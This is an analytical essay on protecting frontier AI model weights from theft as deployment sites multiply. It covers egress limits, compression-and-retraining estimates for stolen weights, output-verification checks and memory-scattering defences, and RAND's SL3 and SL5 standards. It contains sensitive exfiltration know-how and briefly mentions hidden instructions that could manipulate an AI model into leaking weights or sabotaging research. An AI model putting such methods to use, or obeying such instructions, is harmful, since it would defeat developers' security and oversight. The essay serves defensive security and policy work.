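OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as a way of helping allies gain access to advanced AI "responsibly and securely", and stressed that it had coordinated with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*. American companies would run the machines, and their contracts with G42 could set out who may enter and what they may touch. This is a real advantage over selling the chips to G42 and letting it run them. But a contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong. If the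 weights were stolen, OpenAI could sue G42, but winning would not get them back.

Supporters also argue that customers who cannot get American AI will buy Chinese AI. This became more plausible in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. In a test by British and American government institutes, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. A Gulf state that chose Kimi K3 would get a weaker model, but no foreign government could switch off its copy.

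The June order made the usual argument for keeping weights in the United States, that foreign customers can reach American models over the internet, less convincing. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Mythos and Fable without warning, and France's president said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally and let it use GPS. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep control over inference. For a closed American model, control over inference would require a local copy of the weights.

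Critics worry that the host or its partners will pass American technology on to China. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China reduces this risk, but the promise is hard to check for weights. Inspectors can check whether G42 has diverted chips by counting those in the building, but this method doesn't work for weights because copying them leaves the original in place.

The United States could use its control over chips to demand better protection for weights. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centers, and governments could make meeting it a condition of chip exports. The best time to impose the standard would be before construction, because adding protection to a finished building costs more and is sometimes impossible. At Stargate UAE, it is largely too late for the first 200 MW, but not for the 4 GW whose locations the UAE is still choosing.

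A developer could also choose which models to send abroad, for example by running an older model on machines in the Gulf and serving its newest one from the United States. A thief in Abu Dhabi would get only the older model, and the customer would still have a model to use if the US government sent another letter.

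## Inference deployments and the limits on outgoing data

A developer that keeps its newest model in the United States still has to put copies on many machines there, and on more as its customers increase. These machines have to stay connected to the public, but the developer can limit how much data they send out, which would force a thief who controls them to copy the weights out slowly. The protection depends on how far the thief can compress the weights and whether he can find another way to send them.

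### Why serving spreads the weights

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts inference with training, during which the weights change continuously and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. For inference, the developer copies a finished checkpoint to many accelerators, often rented in other companies' data centers, and leaves it in their memory for as long as it offers the model.

A checkpoint that doesn't change is easier to steal in pieces. During training, the weights keep changing, so fragments copied on different days would not match. The checkpoint that serves customers may stay the same for months, so a thief can combine fragments copied on different days or from different sites that run the same version.

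The number of copies depends on demand. If one copy could answer 500 customers at once (an invented figure) and a million people used the model at the busiest moment, the developer would need 2,000 copies. Some of them can be far from customers. At the signal speed in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, a customer 10,000 kilometres away would wait roughly 0.2 seconds longer. The delay would be noticeable in a spoken conversation but would hardly matter for a written answer that takes ten seconds. Developers probably add serving sites mainly because they need more machines and have to use them wherever they are available.

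Jain and colleagues note that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while inference runs on a mix of accelerators in many places. Amazon and Google design their own accelerators, for example, so a protection written for NVIDIA's chips may not work on theirs. When a model is split across several machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for all of them. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because using it slows the model by about 10 to 20 percent.

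### Copies inside government networks

Some copies are on networks that the developer doesn't run. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time, on a classified network. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* confirms the deployment, and its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had named Microsoft as a partner. A private contractor manages Los Alamos for the government. RAND calls this kind of arrangement on-premises deployment, and here it added at least one administrative domain.

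OpenAI apparently delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos by hand. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account, probably from Vox, which sent a journalist to the laboratory. It describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. According to the same account, the Venado supercomputer moved to a secure network only in August, so that researchers could use it for weapons work. If both dates are right, the weights were on Venado for about three months before it had the protection of that network. The laboratory says only that the move happened "earlier this year".

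Claude Gov is a similar case, except that Amazon, a cloud company, runs the machines. Classified networks are probably harder for foreign hackers to enter than commercial data centers. But foreign intelligence services have wanted to recruit people at nuclear weapons laboratories since long before those laboratories held AI models, and someone recruited for weapons secrets might also be able to copy a model. A developer that does not monitor usage there, such as Anthropic, would have little chance of noticing.

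o3 is now an old model, so a state would gain little by stealing it. The risk grows if the government expects to receive each new model soon after its release.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

A 500-word page takes up about 3,000 bytes, so a 2 TB model is as large as about 670 million pages of text. A developer can estimate how much text its customers will request, set an egress limit a little above that, and investigate any machine that reaches it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company uses such limits.

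Under a tight limit, a thief who controls a server has to hide the weights among ordinary answers, and can use only a small share of the traffic before someone notices. The time he needs is:

time = weight size ÷ (compression × outgoing volume × share that goes unnoticed)

This is a simplified form of an equation in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). As an example, assume a 2 TB model, servers that send out 1 TB a day, and a thief who can use 0.1 percent of that without anyone noticing. None of these figures is measured, but the daily volume is realistic, because sending ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million people would total 3 TB.

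- Without compression: 2 TB ÷ (1 × 1 TB per day × 0.001) = 2,000 days
- With sixteenfold compression: 2 TB ÷ (16 × 1 TB per day × 0.001) = 125 days
- With sixteenfold compression and ten times the output: 2 TB ÷ (16 × 10 TB per day × 0.001) = 12.5 days

A theft that takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, is hardly worth attempting, because newer models would have surpassed the stolen one by then. Anthropic surpassed its strongest model of February 2026 within about six months. A theft that takes 125 days, however, could still yield a model close to the best available.

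The 12.5-day figure holds only if all of the additional output passes through servers that the thief controls. If the developer grows by adding nine separate deployments of the same size, and the thief controls only one of the ten, he still needs 125 days. He needs 12.5 days if he has taken over software that all ten deployments use.

Slowing a theft also helps only if someone is likely to discover it before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, which they set at 0.1 percent, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The last column uses a higher p to represent a more watchful developer.

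| Situation | Time needed | Thief's chance of success if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 2,000 days | 14% | Almost zero |
| Sixteenfold compression | 125 days | 88% | 28% |
| Sixteenfold compression, ten times the output | 12.5 days | 99% | 88% |

If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, a thief who needs four months will probably succeed. A limit on outgoing data would therefore do little to protect a compressed model unless the developer also had people and software looking for intruders. RAND observes that advanced hacking groups often remain in a network for years, which suggests that 0.1 percent is not too pessimistic an estimate when the thief is a state.

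The kind of output also makes a large difference. Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of a GPT-4-sized model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 accounts among 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of the output those accounts received, or 0.02 percent of all output. At these upper limits, their equation gives the following times.

| What each user receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
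|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The lower rows are too pessimistic in one respect, because Brown and colleagues keep the daily chance of detection the same however much data the thief sends. They acknowledge that greater activity might make detection more likely. Still, the table shows that an egress limit designed for text becomes nearly useless once the same servers also send video. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the language model's machines.

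### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can accept much more damage from compression because he can repair the model by retraining it on his own machines.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to several sizes, retrained it briefly, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column applies each result to the 2 TB example above.

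| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Time to send a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 2,000 days |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 254 days |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 144 days |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 73 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2,000 days |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 376 days |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 283 days |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 190 days |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. Retraining used one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what Alibaba had used to train the model originally. A model that started from random weights and received the same retraining scored 25.6, so the thief could not replace the stolen weights by training a model from scratch on that few tokens.

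The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It received only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, and that may explain much of the difference. A state could do far more retraining. Still, the 125-day figure rests on a result from a model several hundred times smaller than a frontier model, and that result did not hold for the only larger model that was retrained and tested.

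The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion weights, might compress 160-fold, which would reduce the 2,000 days to 12.5. This estimate is based only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Brown and colleagues did not retrain the compressed model or check whether it could still answer questions. The estimate is a reason to worry that large models compress better than small ones, but I would not plan around the 160-fold figure.

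The amount of data a thief must send out depends on how far he can compress the weights, so a developer gains no protection from already serving its model at 4 bits per weight. If one bit per weight is enough for the thief, a model with a trillion weights comes to 125 gigabytes whatever precision the developer used.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of defending the weights themselves:

- **Making them harder to compress.** They retrained a model so that its weights followed fewer patterns. This raised the size of the compressed file by only about 3 to 10 percent, which would turn 125 days into 138 at best.
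- **Changing them regularly.** A developer can rearrange some of the weights mathematically without affecting the answers, so that fragments from different days no longer fit together. But a thief can undo much of the rearrangement. They recovered one layer of a model cheaply, while recovering a whole model appeared much harder.
- **Marking them.** They hid a 128-bit label in a layer, giving the time and place of that copy. Adding it took 0.1 seconds, and they could still read it without error after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

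The label cannot stop a theft, but it becomes more useful as the number of sites grows. A developer that found its model on someone else's server could tell which data center had leaked it and where to look for the intruder. The label would help less against a state, which can keep a stolen model on its own classified network, where the developer will never see it.

### Checking the answers

Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce the share of traffic that a thief can use unnoticed. Their method relies on a language model's answers being almost repeatable. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. An answer that a thief has altered to carry data will differ from the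 recalculated one.

The system works in four steps:

1. A gateway between the model and the internet records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and runs them through its own trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token in the answer, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token.
4. If too many tokens are unlikely, the developer can block the answer, slow down the account or investigate the server.

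Because of small rounding differences between machines, rerunning a model on the same question may not reproduce its answer exactly. When Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers had only one possible continuation at about 95 percent of points. The figure was 99.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines. A thief can hide data in the answers only at points where unaltered answers might also differ.

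The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real users and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most information any thief could send in tokens the checker would accept, rather than counting how many sample attacks it caught. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was under 0.5 percent of what a thief could send without the check. That lowers the limit from about 16 bits per token to 0.08, or one bit every 12 or so tokens. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model from servers that send out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

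This ceiling is higher than the 0.1 percent assumed earlier. At 0.5 percent, the 2 TB model would take 400 days to steal without compression and 25 days with sixteenfold compression. The paper's 200-day estimate is also for uncompressed weights. An actual thief would probably get less than the ceiling allows, because he would have to find an efficient way to use every opportunity. But he might look for questions that leave the model more room to vary, and the paper doesn't establish how much that would help.

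The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. At 1 percent, a legitimate 500-token answer would trigger five false alarms on average, while at 0.01 percent there would be one for every 20 such answers. The lower rate would be much more practical, especially for a developer that wanted to block suspicious answers before sending them.

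The check should take fairly little compute. The verification server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which uses the hardware about three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer did. The server can also check a random sample instead of every message. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. A developer would want to find many more before accusing anyone, and a sample of 12,460 would very probably include at least 100.

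Nobody has shown publicly that this method works on a frontier model. The largest model tested is more than 30 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. Many services also speed up their answers by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues think they can adapt the method to such services, but did not test the adaptation.

Both papers assume that the thief already controls the server and can read the weights on it, so neither estimates how often a state would get that far. Both leave out physical theft, such as a technician walking out with a drive. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing or power use, and they assume that the thief cannot tamper with the log, predict which messages the system will check, or take over the verification server.

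That last assumption matters because the verification server holds another copy of the weights. The server only has to report whether an answer passed, so the developer can restrict its connection far more tightly than a customer-facing server's. But someone has to build, isolate and guard it, and a developer that serves its model through three cloud companies may need one at each.

### Ways out that have no limit

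An egress limit protects the weights only if it covers every connection they could leave through. Suppose ten deployments hold the same model, and nine have a limit that would make stealing the weights take 125 days. At the tenth, somebody has forgotten to limit the backup system, which can send 10 gigabits per second. A thief could send out all 2 TB of weights through it, uncompressed, in 27 minutes.

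Rinberg and colleagues list some of these other exits, including developers' own machines, fine-tuning jobs that write weights to shared storage, and backups. A thief who has copied an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded store needs only the key from the well-guarded site, and the key is too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to stop.

The attacks that Jain and colleagues studied bypass the serving software. The attacker may control a neighbouring machine in the same data center or another customer's accelerator on the same internal network, or may have attached a device to the server. The attacker then reads the weights from the memory of the accelerator running the model and sends them out through their own connection. The developer's limit on outgoing data from its own servers has no effect on that connection, and a checker that examines customers' answers would find nothing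 wrong with them.

Reading the memory helps an attacker because serving software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. In a test on NVIDIA accelerators, Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a copy of the memory within about eight hours. Their defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights across the memory in random order and periodically rearranges them. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time, and they measured no slowdown in the model.

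CloakLM offers no protection if the attacker controls the serving software, which must store the location of each piece. The compression and verification papers assume an attacker with that control, so a developer would want both kinds of defence in every deployment. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as making theft harder, not as a guarantee against it, since the attacker still obtains all the data and a state could spend far longer than eight hours reassembling it. CloakLM also relies on functions of NVIDIA's software, so other companies' accelerators would need their own version.

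A new deployment with a different operator makes all of this harder. In its own building, a developer can put a single limit on all the data leaving the site. A cloud company cannot do this in a building shared by many customers, some of whom have good reasons to send out terabytes a day. The limit has to apply only to the machines that hold the model, and the cloud company's own tools for repair, backup and remote management have access to those machines. The developer may not be allowed to restrict those tools, and may not even know about all of them. If the cloud company sells the model through its own service, it presumably also runs the gateway whose log the verification server would rely on.

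If each new deployment had an independent 5 percent chance of an overlooked exit (again, only an illustration), ten deployments would have a 40 percent chance of at least one. With separate operators, a thief who controls one gets only a tenth of the output, but that would give little protection if he could take the weights out through an exit with no limit.

If Anthropic's ASL-3 protections extend to its cloud deployments, as Jason Clinton said, the limits on outgoing data presumably apply there too. A developer could check this without risking anything valuable by putting a file of random numbers, as large as the model, on the same machines as the weights. It could then hire testers to get the file out by any route they could find, including the operator's own tools. The time they needed would be a much better measure than the formula, and the developer could repeat the test whenever it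 added an operator. On a classified network, the developer would need the government's permission and might not be allowed to see the result.

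## How security is being built and how long it takes

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten security controls, including a limit on outgoing data. The August report lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is, though Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them from the public and did not reveal which six. A developer can extend some of these controls, such as the keys employees log in with, to a new site with little extra work, but each site needs its own walls, guards and vetted technicians.

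### Anthropic's ten controls

The last column of this table is an inference from how such controls usually work, and Anthropic's own arrangements may differ.

| Control | How it hinders a thief | Where the work falls |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Copying terabytes out takes longer and is easier to notice | Each site |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest or hacked employee cannot open the weights alone | Once |
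| Approved-software lists | Employees' devices refuse to run malware, however it arrived | Once |
| Hardware security keys | A fake login page collects nothing useful | Once |
| Device authorisation | A stolen password does not work on the thief's own computer | Once |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can write the weights to storage outside the protected area | Once per cloud company |
| Hourly re-login for privileged cloud accounts | A stolen session soon stops working | Once per cloud company |
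| Network segmentation | An intruder in a less sensitive system cannot easily reach the weights | Each site |
| Central monitoring | Software flags unusual activity across all systems | Once, but every site has to send its logs |
| Network source policies | Sensitive operations fail if they come from an unapproved location | Once per cloud company |

A hacker who wants an engineer's login might send her a link to a convincing copy of the company's login page. If she types her password there, he gets it, but he still can't log in because her hardware key responds only to the real page's web address. He could then get her to open an infected file, but her laptop won't run the program inside because nobody has approved it. If he steals a session token, the data that proves she has logged in, it works only from approved locations, and for the most privileged accounts it expires within an hour.

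The attacker's best remaining option is to take over the laptop, perhaps through a flaw in an approved program. His requests then come from an approved device in an approved place, but he still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights.

That employee has to pay attention. Anthropic describes a similar problem with its coding assistant, which asks engineers to confirm many of its commands before running them. The company considers this review weak against even simple tricks, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop looking closely. If an approver let through one malicious request in 50, a hacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approved, unless the refusals exposed him first.

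A state might attack the controls themselves. An intruder who took over the approval system could approve his own requests, possibly for every site at once, so the developer has to protect such one-time controls especially well.

Anthropic plans for six categories of threat, including physical attacks, but none of the ten controls is a guard, a wall or a door. The list covers only notable controls, and the cloud companies guard most of the buildings. In its security roadmap, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centers on October 19 because it is building more of its own. It also added goals for platform security, as it is using more bare-metal machines, which run without a cloud company's hypervisor.

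### The cost of each new site

If the one-time work costs F and the work at each site costs s, a developer with n sites pays:

total cost = F + n × s

Going from three sites to 30 leaves F about the same and multiplies the rest by ten. Reusing one building design or approving a supplier once for all sites can reduce s, but someone still has to inspect arriving equipment and install the encryptors at each building.

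Staffing is harder to economise on. The two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty at a site takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites would need about 25 fully vetted people and 30 sites about 250, which also gives a spy many more people to approach.

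### What developers have invested

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its systems. Where necessary, the effort took precedence over other work, including research. In an August 31 post, Anthropic wrote that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

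If the engineers spent three months on this, they did about 37 person-years of work, some of it on reliability and privacy. An attacker in RAND's strongest category, with 1,000 people, would do that much in two weeks. We can't predict from these amounts of work whether an attack would succeed, because one good change can defeat months of an attacker's work, but an overlooked connection can let the attacker bypass that change.

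Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a backup system that someone forgot to restrict should no longer be able to send data out. Its internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder in one service to pose as another. Anthropic does not say how many accounts still have access or whether testers tried to steal the weights after these changes.

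Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside firms run. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in such a firm's systems. They did not involve stolen weights, but even with 150 extra engineers, the company had not found the problem.

The time skilled attackers need to succeed would reveal much more about security than the number of engineers does. In Anthropic's tests of its filters for requests about biological weapons, an automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best results that outside testers had produced over weeks or months. A developer could run the same kind of test against a dummy copy of its model weights and publish the results.

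Some of the controls are also not new. Anthropic already named egress limits, two-person authorisation and control over the software on employees' devices in its 2025 report on ASL-3. It may have greatly improved all three since then, for example by applying them to more systems, but a list of controls cannot show this.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. By January 1, 2027, it also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The company redacts parts of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can only partly check its progress.

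Anthropic's work on isolated networks is the part most relevant to states, and its *Previous goals* (2026) records how the plan changed. In February, Anthropic proposed a very small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In April, it gave itself until May 15 to list the components needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. In May, it moved the deadline to September 30 to put the resources into broader hardening first. It was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

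By October, Anthropic had listed the controls, built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much the restrictions would slow its staff down. It had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that it has become more optimistic about the networks. An isolated network in an ordinary building would stop many remote hackers, but it would do much less to stop a technician whom a state had bribed to remove a drive.

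The February list of candidates included two ideas for guarding against insiders, including cloud companies' staff. One was a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's entire development, and the other was a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk roles. Anthropic selected neither as one of its two ambitious projects, though it may be pursuing them elsewhere. Its second project was a way to check that answers come from a particular set of weights, which helps more against tampering than against theft.

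OpenAI and Google have at least taken part in planning for stronger security. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Vijay Bolina, who formerly held the same post at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees. The acknowledgements do not imply that these people endorse the whole draft, and they are not evidence that any of the three companies has budgeted for it.

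### Security against criminals within a year

The nearest target is SL3, the level meant to defend against criminal gangs and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, sets out 262 controls for reaching that level, covering 31 routes of attack. RAND's 2024 catalogue has a similar number of routes, 30, after excluding the eight that probably require a state. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures that many organisations already use.

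RAND intends a company to put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. Over 12 months, that is about five controls a week. A large developer presumably has many of them already, which would make the pace realistic. But the timeline is a design aim, and a developer with several cloud partners would need their cooperation for some of the work. A developer that started when the framework came out would finish between February and August 2027 and would still not have a defence against states.

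Ordinary security certifications are poorly suited to sites that train frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of these sites. Most of the standards are written for networks where defenders can inspect traffic at the boundary and at internal checkpoints. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators at very high speed, over connections without such checkpoints. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up.

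Even when monitoring raises an alarm, the operator may hesitate to disconnect a cluster, because doing so can stop a training run and waste expensive computing time. A company therefore needs to decide in advance who may give the order. The think tank recommends writing response plans for theft of weights and for tampering with checkpoints. It also wants operators to give their strongest protection to the network that controls servers remotely, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster.

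The US government has begun work on standards for these sites. In the draft SP 800-239, released on July 27, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They identify where AI sites differ and suggest basic protections, including some against attacks on remote-management controllers and start-up firmware. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the rest of the site, including the building and staff, to a separate initiative.

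Guo and Tomlinson took comments until September 25. Their analysis is meant to inform later guidelines, which private companies will be free to ignore unless a law or contract requires otherwise. The missing parts were at least being discussed by July, when NIST (2026) held a workshop whose programme included talks on RAND's SL3 framework, a broader framework for AI data center standards, and adapting the government's rules for secret facilities to AI sites.

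### What an SL5 site needs

The draft SL5 standard is the most ambitious of these documents. The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but does not expect them to operate at that level all the time. Developers would complete the slow preparations early so that they could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the project, gives a target of three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

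Thiergart and colleagues therefore focus this first version on work that takes years: building facilities, acquiring hardware and setting up an organisation that can run them. They base the facility rules on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms in which officials handle secret intelligence. All machines and workstations on the protected network must be inside "Red Zones" that meet an appropriate part of these rules. The last column below is again an inference.

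| Rule | Purpose | Adding it to a finished site |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with protected openings for pipes, ducts and cables | Leaves no gap for people or devices | Very disruptive, since crews must work around running machines |
| Radio shielding and separate power conditioning | Keeps revealing signals from leaving through the air or the power lines | Very disruptive, because the shield has to enclose the whole zone |
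| Shielded racks for machines that use the weights | Blocks signals closer to their source | Requires moving the servers |
| Entry through two interlocking doors | Stops an intruder from following an employee in | Fairly easy if there is space |
| Alarms with a guard response within 5 or 15 minutes | Limits an intruder's time inside | Easy for the alarms, harder at remote locations for the guards |
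| Hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave cables that leave the zone | Prevents tapping | Requires digging, and is costly over long distances |

The shielding protects against a kind of attack that operators of ordinary data centers rarely consider. Electronic equipment emits faint radio signals, and its power use varies as it works. A nearby attacker can sometimes use these signals and variations to infer what the equipment is processing. IAPS lists such attacks among the most neglected threats to AI data centers and says that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. An attacker would struggle to collect terabytes of weights this way, but might obtain the key to an encrypted copy stolen elsewhere.

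How quickly guards must respond depends on how the site stores its secrets. The five-minute limit applies when secret material is accessible outside a safe, as the contents of a running server presumably are. An insider can remove and hide a drive in less than five minutes, so guards help only if the site also uses encryption and the two-person rule.

Thiergart and colleagues would let a developer follow only some of the rules if it is concerned only about theft of weights and keys, and not also about sabotage or stolen ideas. The soundproofing in ICD 705, for example, seems much more useful for protecting a conversation about a training technique than for protecting a file.

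Inside a weight enclave, researchers could not write and run code interactively as they do today, because all code would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. They could still try experiments quickly on the wider protected network, but without direct access to the weights. Losing interactive work may be the largest everyday burden of SL5, and Anthropic's prototypes are a sensible way to estimate that burden before anyone builds a campus around the rules.

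Some requirements have no reliable schedule. Outside data can contain hidden instructions that manipulate an AI model into, for instance, sabotaging research or helping to leak weights. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers and call for research breakthroughs, which may or may not come by 2029.

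### A data center for inference only

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, describes a more limited data center that could meet SL5 sooner. It would run finished models but not train them, which makes the design simpler. The design relies on three techniques.

Partitioning divides the system into separate areas, or "realms", with strictly controlled communication between them. An intruder who takes over the area that receives questions would not automatically reach the area that holds the weights.

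**Data diodes** are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. In a typical diode, one side can only send light and the other can only detect it, so changing the software cannot reverse the flow. An inference service needs a path in each direction to receive questions and send answers. A hacker could not send commands in through the outgoing path, but weights disguised as answers could still leave through it, so the service would also need an egress limit.

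**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification. Ordinary testing tries some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. RAND applies formal verification to the rules for communication between realms and to other components that need the highest assurance. A proof does not help if the specification is wrong or if someone has physically altered the chip. Proofs also become much harder as a component grows, which is one reason RAND's design includes only the features the building needs.

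RAND accepts serious restrictions in return: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An emergency service that needs a dependable model could probably work within these limits, but a company with a consumer chatbot could not, because it changes its serving software often and each change to a verified component would require checking the proof again. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

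RAND says that such a center can be built today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Both judgements can be right, because protecting inference alone is easier than protecting everything a frontier developer does. But RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so a working building is still some time away. Anthropic's planned isolated inference systems would bring it closer to such a center if Anthropic added the physical protection that its prototypes lacked.

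### Why construction cannot wait

Commercial campuses go up quickly. The first part of Stargate UAE was due about 16 months after the campus was announced. The builders missed that deadline, but by late October 2026 only 17 months had passed since the announcement. Construction may have taken less time than that, since an announcement usually comes before work begins.

A developer that wants to operate at SL5 by the end of 2028 needs the building and its equipment to be ready by the middle of that year, because activation takes up to six months. If construction takes 17 months, it must begin by about the end of January 2027. If shielding and inspections extend it to 24 months, it should have begun in mid-2026. Aiming for the end of 2029 gives the developer another year, but the security requirements have to be in the plans before construction starts.

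Chips take longer, because vendors have to design in the protections that Thiergart and colleagues ask for. If, for illustration, a chip takes three years from first design to delivery, vendors would have had to start designing in those protections by mid-2025, before the draft existed, to have the chip in place by mid-2028.

Developers may be able to solve part of the problem without waiting for a vendor. They could restrict the enclave to a fixed set of programs that combine many steps into one, and verify that none of them can leak data alone or together with the others. This could make the developer's own software more complicated, and it would not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it.

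Converting a finished campus is possible in principle but very expensive. Stargate UAE's planned 1 GW will cost about $30 billion. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, closing the site for six months to install shielding would waste a tenth of that life, or roughly $3 billion, not including the cost of the work. An operator could lose less by converting one hall at a time, but thousands of construction workers would then be working next to running servers.

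The timetable may also be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as AI research as early as the beginning of 2027. That is at least a year before the task force's target, and the draft names a developer close to automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. These forecasts are uncertain, but a developer that waits until they are confirmed will have no time left to build the security it needs.

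RAND urged in 2024 that investment start immediately. Companies have reason to delay because they would pay for the shielding now and might never need it. IAPS adds that a private company is likely to spend too little because part of the harm from a theft falls on its competitors and on national security. Government money could correct this. Omer Nevo, chief technology officer of Irregular, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, like the task force, wants to make SL5 available in case it becomes necessary, without requiring companies to adopt it now.

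A developer could limit the cost by building only one or two SL5 sites for its most capable models, as long as it did not also serve those models from ordinary campuses.

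## Does the growth outpace the hardening?

If a developer adds sites faster than it hardens them, its weights can become easier to steal even while it spends more on security. The argument that this is happening has four premises:

1. The places that hold frontier weights are multiplying quickly.
2. The new places hold the most capable models.
3. Each new place gives a state a route to the weights that it did not already have.
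4. Protection at each place improves too slowly to make up for the added places.

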